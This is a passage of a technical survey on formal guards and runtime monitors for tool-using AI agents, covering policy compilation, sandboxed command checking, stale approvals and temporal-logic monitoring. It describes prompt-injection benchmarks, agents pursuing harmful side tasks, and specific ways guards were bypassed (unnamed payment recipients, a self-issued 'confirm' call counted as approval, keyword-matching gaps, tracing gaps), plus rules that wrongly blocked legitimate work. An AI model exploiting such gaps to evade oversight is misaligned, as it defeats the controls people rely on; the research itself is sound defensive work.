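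*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) lists several advantages of Cedar. People can read its rules, theorem provers support guarantees about its logic, and its evaluator is fast. Developers can also supply a schema that describes the valid actions and data, which lets Cedar reject a rule that refers to anything the schema doesn't define.

A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, and can consider other facts about the request. Cedar decides each request separately and keeps no trace of earlier ones. To enforce the shop's rule, other software would have to record the result of the lookup and include the customer's ID with each later request. Cedar could then compare the ID with the owner of the order. That software becomes part of the trusted base, because a wrong ID would lead Cedar to a wrong decision.

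Meta combines three different checks in LlamaFirewall, a system it runs in production, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies. LlamaFirewall looks for attempts to manipulate the language model, examines the agent's written reasoning for signs that it has left its goal, and analyses generated code for security flaws. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, it reduced the success rate of attacks by 90%, to 1.75%. The first two checks rely on judging text, so they don't provide the kind of guarantee that an exact rule about a call's arguments can.

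### Translations that lose the meaning

Any of these guards can work as designed and still enforce the wrong rule. The risk is greater when a language model translates the policy into rules, because the result usually looks correct.

Planetarium is a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning tasks into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists a task's objects, starting facts and goal. Planetarium checks whether each translation means the same as a correct one. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given no examples, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time on this benchmark, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%.

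So a syntax checker would have caught about 4% of GPT-4o's translations and missed another 71% that were syntactically valid but wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's much stronger models would probably do better. Planning problems also differ from safety policies. But the type of error is the same, and Dantas and colleagues point out that a verifier working from a wrong formula can report no violations in an unsafe plan.

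Wang and colleagues give examples of AgentSpec rules, written by OpenAI's o1, that were too broad or too narrow. Asked to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 prohibited all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule to protect system files covered only the files named in the examples o1 had seen. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. o1's rules caught 87% of the risky code and worked in 5 of the 8 driving scenarios.

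Kamath and colleagues had more success using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the τ-bench retail policy into Agent-C rules. The translated rules and the hand-written ones both gave 100% compliance, with 42.1% of tasks completed. However, the test covered only ordinary tasks and one small agent model, Qwen3-8B.

People make similar mistakes. The shop's policy accepts a name and postcode as well as an email address, but Kamath and colleagues' example authentication rule mentions only the email lookup. Used alone, it would block a customer who had correctly given a name and postcode. Refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but their formal refund rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Another rule or the refund tool itself would have to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

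### Compiling a written policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns a written policy into a guard. A language model extracts candidate rules from the text several times, and the compiler keeps those that appear often enough. Ordinary software then checks each rule for errors against the list of tools and their arguments. The finished guard makes its decisions without a language model, using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's claims.

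The authentication rule shows why the checks are necessary. The language model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Other candidate rules referred to arguments that their tools don't have.

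The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a shop because of structural errors like these. The final policies contained 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. When a stronger language model extracted the rules, 6 of its 91 candidates still read arguments that didn't exist.

Some rules are structurally sound but still block legitimate work. To find them, Yu and colleagues replay the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a guard. During development, they found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in conversations the agent had handled correctly. This test needs no formal statement of the policy's purpose, but it can find only problems that occur in the recordings.

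On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the unguarded agent violated the airline policy in 234 of 353 calls that changed data, or 66.3%. With the compiled guard, it did so in 3 of 116, or 2.6%. For the shop, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These figures count violations of a formal version of the policy, and writing that version required interpreting the policy. For example, the airline requires confirmation before changes, and under a more permissive reading of that clause, the unguarded agent's violation rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

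In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the compiled policy was both too strict and too loose. It allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. In 288 attack runs, it blocked every payment to the attacker's account. It also blocked a legitimate payment to an account whose number appeared only in the bill. In 8 runs, the agent responded to the planted instruction by sending money to someone the user had paid before. The policy permitted these payments, although the user had not asked for them.

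Yu and colleagues compared this guard with Progent, which uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of the runs with Progent and 46.5% of those without a guard. Most of the successful attacks against Progent involved requests that didn't name the recipient, such as paying a bill "like last month". The policy Progent derived from such a request couldn't restrict the recipient's account, so the attacker's account number passed the check. A rule from the bank's written policy doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request.

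### Inferring a specification from the request

Often there is no written policy, and the user's instruction is the only source for a specification. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses a language model to translate the instruction into facts in the logic language Prolog. It then turns the goal into a plan, in which each step has a precondition that must be true before it and a postcondition that becomes true after it. When the agent proposes an action, a Prolog program checks whether earlier steps have established its precondition.

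For the shop, the plan could first look up the customer, which establishes `customer_known`, and then read the order, which requires it. But Sofia Li's request mentions only a camera and an order number, so the language model would have to add authentication as an unstated safety requirement. An instruction is also a poor source for rules that protect the shop from its customers, because the customer who writes it may be dishonest.

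Batole and colleagues illustrate their method with the instruction to transfer $500 to Alice if the user's balance exceeds $1,000. The first translation records the threshold of 1,000. The plan then has one step that checks the balance and another that makes the transfer, and the precondition for the transfer is `balance_known(B)`. The printed plan is valid Prolog and keeps the steps in order, but it never compares B with 1,000. If the balance were $200, the check would still pass, and the only remaining protection would be a request for the user's confirmation.

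RefineAct also checks actions against a list of dangerous text patterns, such as a command that deletes a whole disk. If an action fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and up to three attempts to correct it. If all three fail, the agent may still take its last proposed action, unless that action is to declare the task finished. RefineAct is therefore not a sound guard, even when the specification is correct.

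The evaluation used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. GPT-4o assigned these scores, so they depend on its judgement. RefineAct sent back 27% of the agents' 1,081 proposed actions for revision, usually because the agent had skipped a step or tried to finish too early. The agent then found an acceptable action in 68% of those cases. Failures remained most common with smart-home devices and robots, at 48%. Batole and colleagues link this to the agent's difficulty in correcting its actions there, where it succeeded in only 51% of cases.

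A specification inferred from a request can help an agent do things in the right order. But a person should read the specification before relying on it for anything irreversible, because details can be lost, as the threshold was.

### Proving invariants about the policy

Engineers can look for errors in a policy by stating an invariant that the policy should guarantee and trying to prove it. For the shop, the invariant could be that no customer's data has left the database unless that customer has authenticated. A solver then searches for a trace that the policy allows but that breaks the invariant. Any trace it finds shows the author what is wrong with the policy.

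Suppose the policy restricts `get_order_details`, but its author forgot that the shop has another tool that returns a customer's address. Because the invariant covers all customer data, the solver can reveal the omission by producing a trace in which the agent calls the address tool first. This works only if someone has correctly recorded which tools return customer data.

An invariant of this kind can't detect the rule that blocked every tool, because a policy that allows nothing never discloses any data and so satisfies the invariant. The policy's author also has to check whether some permitted trace ends with the customer's order on the screen. Under the faulty rule, the customer starts out unauthenticated, so no tool can run and the customer's status never changes. The search never leaves its starting state, which shows that the agent can never read an order.

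Some tools automate part of this analysis. The Cedar translator in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* rejects sets of rules so contradictory that no request can satisfy them. It also checks, less exactly, whether the rules reflect the original instructions. Yu and colleagues describe FORGE, which can find contradictory or redundant rules and work out the conditions under which an action is possible. Ray's results show that such questions have guaranteed answers only if the policy language is limited enough.

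A proof about the policy can't close the specification gap either, because whoever writes the invariant may also misunderstand what people wanted. If a language model writes both the policy and the invariant from the same text, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof can still succeed. VeriGuard has this weakness, and Miculicich and colleagues say its formal guarantee depends on a user checking that the constraints match the user's intent.

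The invariant may also use a concept that is too weak. In the τ-bench shop, finding a customer by email counts as authentication, so anyone who knows Sofia Li's email address can read her order. The guard would be working correctly, and the proof that nobody sees customer data without authentication would still be valid. To find this problem, someone has to consider a concrete case, such as a former partner typing in her address, and decide whether the shop should allow it.

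## How can a guard judge a command whose effects cannot be read from its text?

A guard for tool calls can read the recipient or order number in the proposed call. But many agents also use a shell, a program that runs the commands the agent types. If the agent types `python report.py`, the guard has little to check, because the effects depend on the contents of the script, the files present when it runs and any other programs it starts.

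A command can be misleading even when its full text is visible. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, describe a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a computer games service. The updater cleared its own folder with the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. If a user started the script from inside that folder, the variable `STEAMROOT` could be empty, and the line then deleted every file the user could change. The script set the variable more than 300 lines earlier.

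The tool SaSh simulates a script before the script runs, using symbols for values that are not yet known. It found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. However, it is designed to catch accidents under ordinary conditions, and it generally assumes that commands succeed. It also relies on written descriptions of what each command does, and an agent under an attacker's influence can run a program that has no such description.

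Running the command would reveal its effects, but by then it might have deleted files or sent a secret to a stranger. The guard therefore needs a way to run the command while holding back its effects.

### Running the command in a disposable copy

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a guard from Google DeepMind and others that does this in six steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system.
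2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.
3. It sends network traffic through a proxy, which holds each request before it leaves the machine.
4. It translates these observations into abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that site".
5. It checks the abstract actions against the policy.
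6. It commits the file changes to the real system if the policy allows every action, and otherwise discards them.

The disposable copy builds on try, a tool that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* for inspecting a command's effects before accepting them. The tool places an empty layer over the real files, so the command reads the originals but its changes go into the layer, without duplicating the whole disk. Deleting a file leaves a marker in the layer that hides the original. Five scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long to run with the tool. Lamprou and colleagues designed it for mistakes and accidents, and they exclude programs that actively attempt to escape it. Tether has to deal with such programs, so it adds the tracing and the proxy.

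Tether can't recall a network request after forwarding it, so it checks each one while the command is still running, using the actions observed so far, and then forwards or drops it. If the command breaks a rule after a request has been forwarded, Tether can only discard the file changes.

The translation in step 4 requires some guesswork, since system calls show which files a program read and wrote but not what it did with the data in between. Tether assumes the worst, so if a process has read one file and then writes to another, Tether treats the write as a copy, even if the two files have nothing in common. If the process has read several files, Tether treats the write as a combination of all of them. If a process reads a file and then prints anything to the terminal, Tether assumes that the agent has seen the file.

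### Labels that follow the data

Tether attaches security labels to files, network sites and the agent's context, the text the language model works from. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels a and b have a join, written a ⊔ b. The join is the lowest label that is at least as high as both.

One of Tether's lattices orders confidentiality labels as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, so the join Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive. Another orders trustworthiness labels as Trusted < Untrusted. A label in the combined lattice has one part from each, and the join works on each part separately. For example, combining a (Sensitive, Trusted) file with a (Public, Untrusted) web page gives data labelled (Sensitive, Untrusted).

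Each action allowed by the policy updates the labels. In the main rules below, c is the label of the agent's context and L(f) is the label of file f's contents.

| Abstract action | Update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read f | c becomes c ⊔ L(f) | The agent has now seen the contents |
| Write to f | L(f) becomes L(f) ⊔ c | The new text may come from anything the agent has seen |
| Copy f to g | L(g) becomes L(f) | The data moves without reaching the agent |
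| Combine f and g into h | L(h) becomes L(f) ⊔ L(g) | The result may contain data from both |
| Upload f | No change | The policy checks the labels before the upload |

The complete rules for copying and combining also join in a label for the destination folder.

In the running example, the file `data/servers.csv` contains a company's inventory and is Sensitive, while `scratch/report.txt` is Public. The agent may upload status reports to api.github.com, and a simple version of the policy allows an upload only if the file is Public. The agent proposes the following steps, the first and third of which are the same command.

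| Step | Label of the report before | Decision | Label of the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file into the report, the label follows each copy and the guard still refuses the upload. A different file copied from a public template stays Public, so the agent can upload it. The same rule works for any number of successive copies.

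The simple policy doesn't stop the agent from reading the inventory and typing it into a new request. A fuller version prevents this by checking c ⊔ L(f) instead of L(f) alone, but once the agent has seen the inventory, it can't upload even a public file to an outside site. Running a script that reads the inventory and prints only "OK" has the same effect, because of the assumption about printed output. None of Tether's actions lowers the context's label. Sistla and colleagues note that designers could add an action that does, for releasing data deliberately, but their own policy didn't need it.

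### What the proofs cover

Tether's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Tether uses the same definition of a policy in the proofs and in its decisions at run time.

Some of the proofs apply to every policy. They show that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal, that a policy can't bypass another policy it requires, that rule order doesn't matter, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. Sistla and colleagues also proved seven invariants that hold for allowed traces of any length under the 24-rule policy from their experiments. One is that Secret data never leaves the local machine or network, and another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing Sensitive or Untrusted data. A language model helps write these proofs, but Lean checks them, so an error by the model can't make a false theorem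 pass.

All these results are about sequences of abstract actions. They apply to a real command only if Tether correctly translates the command's system calls into those actions, and nobody has proved that it always does. They also depend on the operating system kernel, the tracer, the file system layer, the proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime working correctly.

To test the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each step with a randomly chosen mechanism, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack the system in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third. The failures came from gaps in the tracing, which the Lean proofs don't cover because they start from the abstract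 actions. Testing like this can't rule out further gaps.

### Results on two benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether by replaying recordings of coding agents, called trajectories. In some the agent only did its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. One set of recordings, MonitoringBenchHonest, covers system administration, with 88 main tasks and 4 harmful side tasks. The other, LinuxArena, covers larger software projects, with over 340 main tasks and 81 harmful side tasks. They also tested Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge proposed commands, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

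| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful trajectories blocked | Harmless trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
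| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

The 100% figures apply only to trajectories that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope. They first removed recordings they couldn't replay faithfully. Of the rest, they kept those in which every action ran in the foreground, left a trace Tether could capture, and had a meaning Tether could model. These criteria excluded work by background processes and databases, as well as attacks that break no rule about access or data flow, such as a harmful change to code the agent is allowed to edit.

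A large share of the trajectories fell outside this scope. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena trajectories require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by prohibiting background processes and databases, but this would also block a lot of ordinary work. It isn't entirely clear what total these percentages are based on, so they don't give an overall detection rate.

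The selection favours Tether in the comparison with Auto Mode, which can at least try to judge content. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by testing drafts on benchmark recordings, so the false-block rates might be higher on new tasks. The results are good evidence that a fixed policy can stop many real attacks without stopping most work, but they don't show how many attacks Tether would miss in practice.

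Tether blocked 74 harmless trajectories. In 50 of them, the agent changed protected system files without being asked to by the task, often while installing software. In another 7, it contacted undeclared sites. In the other 17, it ran a command that opened secret files, such as a search of the whole disk, and Tether had to assume that the agent had read them. When attacks are rare, most blocks can be false even if a guard blocks only a small share of harmless trajectories. If one trajectory in 1,000 were harmful, a guard that blocked 5% of harmless trajectories would make about 50 false blocks for every attack it stopped.

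### Asking for approval after the command has run

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) also stages file changes and holds back network requests. If a file change violates the policy, the user sees which protected files the command would change and accepts or rejects all of its changes together. Accepting only some could leave the files inconsistent, for example if a command renames a file and updates a reference to it elsewhere. If the policy blocks a network request, the agent can ask for permission to contact that site in a later command.

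Flowsh stores each label with its file, so labels persist across agent sessions and computer restarts. Its example policy is more permissive than Tether's about confidential data. It allows a request if the recipient may read the data or if nothing untrusted has influenced the command. The agent can therefore send a confidential file on the user's instructions, but not after reading a web page that might contain planted instructions.

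Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a sandbox that permits everything but asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. With Flowsh, approval requests per completed task fell from 6.7 to 1.2 on 17 office and research tasks, and the completion rate fell from 96.1% to 88.2%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks, requests fell from 9.7 to 0.4 and the completion rate from 77.5% to 67.8%. These figures assume an ideal approver who rejects every attack and accepts everything else.

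Without an approver, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the agent, even though the experiment gave the attacker full control of the language model's output after an attack reached the agent. With this setup, the agent completed 58.8% of the office and research tasks and 61.8% of those on Terminal-Bench. Each shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

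### Changes between the check and the commit

Staging a command creates a delay between the check and the real change, and other people or programs may be using the system in the meantime. Suppose an agent's command finds a file that nothing uses and deletes it in the disposable copy. If a colleague starts using the file before the guard commits the deletion, the deletion does harm even though the check was correct when the guard made it. Tether's evaluation replayed recorded commands one step at a time, so it didn't test such cases.

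*TomasuLLM* (2026), a system that saves time by running tool calls before the agent asks for them, faces the same problem. It records every file that a call read, wrote or looked for without finding. It commits the call's effects only if those records are still valid and the agent makes the same call next.

Approvals and budgets can also go out of date. As with the daily cap on transfers, two requests checked at the same moment can together break a limit, which *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls stale authorization. In experiments reported in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), defences failed to catch permission being withdrawn after the first check if they didn't check again when the action took effect.

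*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three answers to the question of which changes should matter when a guard checks again. In one example, an agent tries to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, to official use. The snapshot must have passed validation, and its database record has a version number that goes up with every change.

| Change after the agent reads the record | Block if anything in the system changed | Block if the record's version changed | Block if a required condition is now false |
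|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit field changes, but the snapshot is still valid | Block | Block | Allow |
| Someone writes an unrelated note elsewhere | Block | Allow | Allow |

Zheng and colleagues tested these checks on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL and made the other change at the worst possible moment. Each method made 3,520 decisions, and in 1,600 of them the other change was harmless. A separate program scored the results using the database's log.

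| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Block if a condition is false | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
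| Lock the record during the check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

Checking before the write was no better than not checking, because the change came between the check and the write. The three successful checks are part of the write, so the database performs each check and its write as a single operation. The lock makes the other writer wait until the agent has finished. A completion counts as safe if the final state is valid, even if the other writer produced it.

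The forced timing exaggerates how often this happens by chance. When other writers acted at random times, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. But an attacker who can influence the timing could cause unsafe writes more often. Similarly, if the guard asks a separate service for permission before writing, someone can revoke the permission after the service has answered. This made 9.1% of decisions unsafe in the forced test.

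The version check also depends on whether the agent or the guard keeps track of which version the agent read. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models, and each proposal had to include the version the model had read. When the guard relied on that number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and the wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version. When the guard itself tracked what the agent had read, there were no unsafe writes.

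Checking conditions is more precise, but it protects only against problems someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an approval that had expired or a deleted file that another job had started to use. The condition check let all five through every time. The version check stopped three, because those three also changed the record's version.

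One repair for the deleted file is to allow deletion only if nothing else refers to it. This worked when the new reference was already in the database before the deletion began. It failed in all 100 trials where adding the reference overlapped with the deletion, because the deletion used a slightly older view of the data. The repair succeeded once both operations had to lock the file's record before checking or changing anything, which increased the typical delay from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

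The information in a refusal affects whether the agent retries. In 1,839 cases where retrying could not be safe, the language models retried 48.2% of the time when the guard reported only that the version had changed and returned a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when the guard returned the current record, to 5.2% when it also reported that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The guard still has to check every retry, but a clear explanation reduces the number it has to block.

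## What must be recorded for a monitor to detect a violation spread over many steps?

An agent can break a policy through a series of tool calls that each look harmless. It might read an inbox, look up past transactions and send a payment. Whether the payment is fraudulent depends on where the agent got the account number and whether anyone approved the transfer. A monitor can check these facts only if the trace records them. Monitors for rules that span several steps have existed for years, but the agent traces available for testing them omit much of the information the rules refer to.

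### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A temporal rule restricts the order or timing of events. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* defines three verdicts for such a rule on a trace that is still growing. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, "true" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

A rule might forbid an agent from paying anyone before the customer has authenticated. The verdict is inconclusive at the start of a session. It becomes false if the agent pays someone before the customer authenticates. If the customer authenticates first, it becomes true and stays true, because the rule covers only the time before authentication. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report an undecided rule as satisfied or violated, which Bauer and colleagues consider misleading.

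Many safety rules, such as "never delete a file without approval", apply for the whole run. A monitor normally can't confirm during the run that such a rule holds, because the next call might violate it. If the monitor reports nothing, the agent has not violated the rule so far.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system for AI agents that divides the inconclusive verdict in two, according to whether the trace would satisfy the rule if the run ended now. Suppose every refund request needs a reply. While a request is unanswered, the trace currently violates the rule, but a later reply can still repair it. ContrAgent therefore lets the agent continue and records a failure only if the session ends without a reply. AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a similar system, also leaves the verdict on such rules until the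 end of the run.

### One rule in metric first-order temporal logic

Consider the rule that an agent may delete an object only if someone approved the deletion of that object in the previous 24 hours. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express it. "Temporal" means that formulas can refer to earlier and later events, "metric" means that they can include time limits, and "first-order" means that they can refer to data, such as which object an approval was for. The rule is:

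□ ∀o. (delete(o) → ◆[0,24] approve(o))

□ means "always", ∀o means "for every object o", and ◆[0,24] means "at some point in the last 24 hours". Deletion here stands for any irreversible action.

MonPoly is a widely used monitor for this logic. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that it looks for violations, so its input is the negation of the rule:

```
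delete(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,24] approve(o)
```

For each event, MonPoly computes every value of o that makes this formula true. Each value identifies an object that the agent deleted without a valid approval. The monitor keeps a table of recent approvals with their times, adding new ones and dropping those that are too old to matter, so it doesn't have to search the whole trace for each event. The table below shows this for six events, with times in hours.

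| Time | Event | Approvals in memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve A | A (0) | No violation |
| 5 | Approve B | A (0), B (5) | No violation |
| 10 | Delete A | A (0), B (5) | No violation |
| 20 | Delete C | A (0), B (5) | Violation: C has no approval |
| 26 | Approve D | B (5), D (26) | No violation |
| 30 | Delete B | D (26) | Violation: B's approval is 25 hours old |

The formula allows one approval to cover repeated deletions of A. If the agent recreated A at hour 11 and deleted it again at hour 12, the approval from hour 0 would still count. Requiring a separate approval for each deletion would take a stricter formula.

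A monitor may have to wait before it can judge a rule about future events. Suppose a manager must approve each report within six days after its publication. MonPoly can't report a violation until it receives an event with a timestamp more than six days after publication, because the approval might still arrive. It rejects rules with no deadline, such as "a manager must eventually approve each report". When a log ends, MonPoly by default proceeds as if no more events occurred. If the log was cut short, it may report an approval as missing even though the manager gave it.

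MFOTL formulas can also contain sums, which are easy to get wrong. One of MonPoly's examples limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. MonPoly reports a total of $12,000 because the formula includes a marker that distinguishes the two withdrawals. Without the marker, the logic would count the two identical entries once, the total would be $6,000, and the monitor would miss the violation.

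### Checking the monitor itself

MonPoly has processed large logs, including more than 26 billion events from Google, but nobody has proved its optimised code correct. Schneider, Basin and colleagues therefore built VeriMon, a version with a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL, described in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. They proved that, for any formula it accepts, VeriMon reports only genuine matches and eventually reports every match the trace establishes. They reused MonPoly's code for reading the formula and the log, which the proof doesn't cover.

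Running both monitors on random formulas and logs revealed two errors in MonPoly. One produced an extra violation after the end of the log, and the other gave wrong results for one form of rule handled by heavily optimised code. VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second in testing, and MonPoly about 23,000. Both process events much faster than an agent makes tool calls.

### Replaying recorded attacks

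*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests temporal rules only on existing recordings of agents. The recordings come from three collections. AgentDojo includes both harmless runs and attacks. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of harmless-looking calls followed by a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

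Software first assigned each tool call to a type by looking for certain words in the tool's name. Each of the five rules covered one type of risky action.

| Type of action | Examples of words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, wipe |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
| Moving money | transfer, payment, purchase |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
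| Changing a device or setting | set_, execute, install |

Each rule requires an approval earlier in the run. These general rules have no time limit and don't check what the approval was for.

| Recordings | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks, at the harmful step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
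| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The 29.3% figure comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. Detection was low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, rather than a risky type of call.

MonPoly, VeriMon, an independently developed monitor called DejaVu and the researchers' own monitor all flagged the same 347 attacks on STAC. This is good evidence that the software evaluated the rules correctly, but not that the rules were good. In one STAC attack, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. This triggered no rule because the word "confirm" made the third call count as an approval, even though the agent had made that call itself.

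Another error came from the list of approval words, which originally included "ack", for "acknowledge". Because "ack" also matches `invite_user_to_slack`, inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and switched off every rule for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this and a related problem with tools that only read data, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. With other reasonable ways of assigning types, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the monitor fired on 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

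In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In 17.7% it fired only at that call, and in 29.9% it never fired. On STAC, only 11.8% of attacks triggered a rule before the harmful step, and 61.5% did so at that step, which is in time for a guard but too late for a monitor that reports after each action. Some of the early warnings may be coincidences, because a rule that fires on every payment can fire on the user's own legitimate payment shortly before an unrelated attack.

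### How many alarms would be right?

As with Tether's false blocks, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are successful attacks. At the AgentDojo rates, the rules would flag about 70 of them, plus 29.3% of the other 9,900 runs, or about 2,900. Only about 2.4% of the alarms (70 of about 2,970) would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of runs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the rate of firing on harmless runs, the share of alarms that are right is:

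pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Across the confidence interval for f, the share of alarms that are right ranges from 1.8% to 3.1%. Better detection would hardly help, because even with d = 100% only 3.3% of alarms would be right. At the present detection rate, f would have to fall to about 0.7% for half of the alarms to be right.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made the same kind of calculation in 2000 for a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught both intrusions but also raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations and factories, and expected the staff to ignore such a detector.

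Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking calls. At an attack rate of 1%, even review would take a lot of work, because people would have to examine about 30% of all runs. The rules would still miss 30% of the attacks.

### Missing approvals and timestamps

The rate of false alarms is high because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o contains an approval. The condition "unless someone approved it" therefore never applies, so the rule about payments flags every payment, and a list of forbidden words would give the same results as temporal logic. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work often involves payments, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

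Better software for reading the recordings can't solve this. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user can't approve anything the agent later proposes. STAC attacks have several user messages, but they work by getting the agent to carry out the harmful step without going back to the user. By contrast, the 1,980 recordings that Kekatos and colleagues examined came from τ-bench, whose policies tell the agent to get confirmation before it changes data.

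| Recordings | Average number of user messages | Runs with a user's approval before the key step |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.0 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.6 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.1 | 52.5% |

The key step is the harmful call in STAC and the change to the data in τ-bench. Approvals are common when the agent and user talk. τ-bench doesn't label any runs as attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

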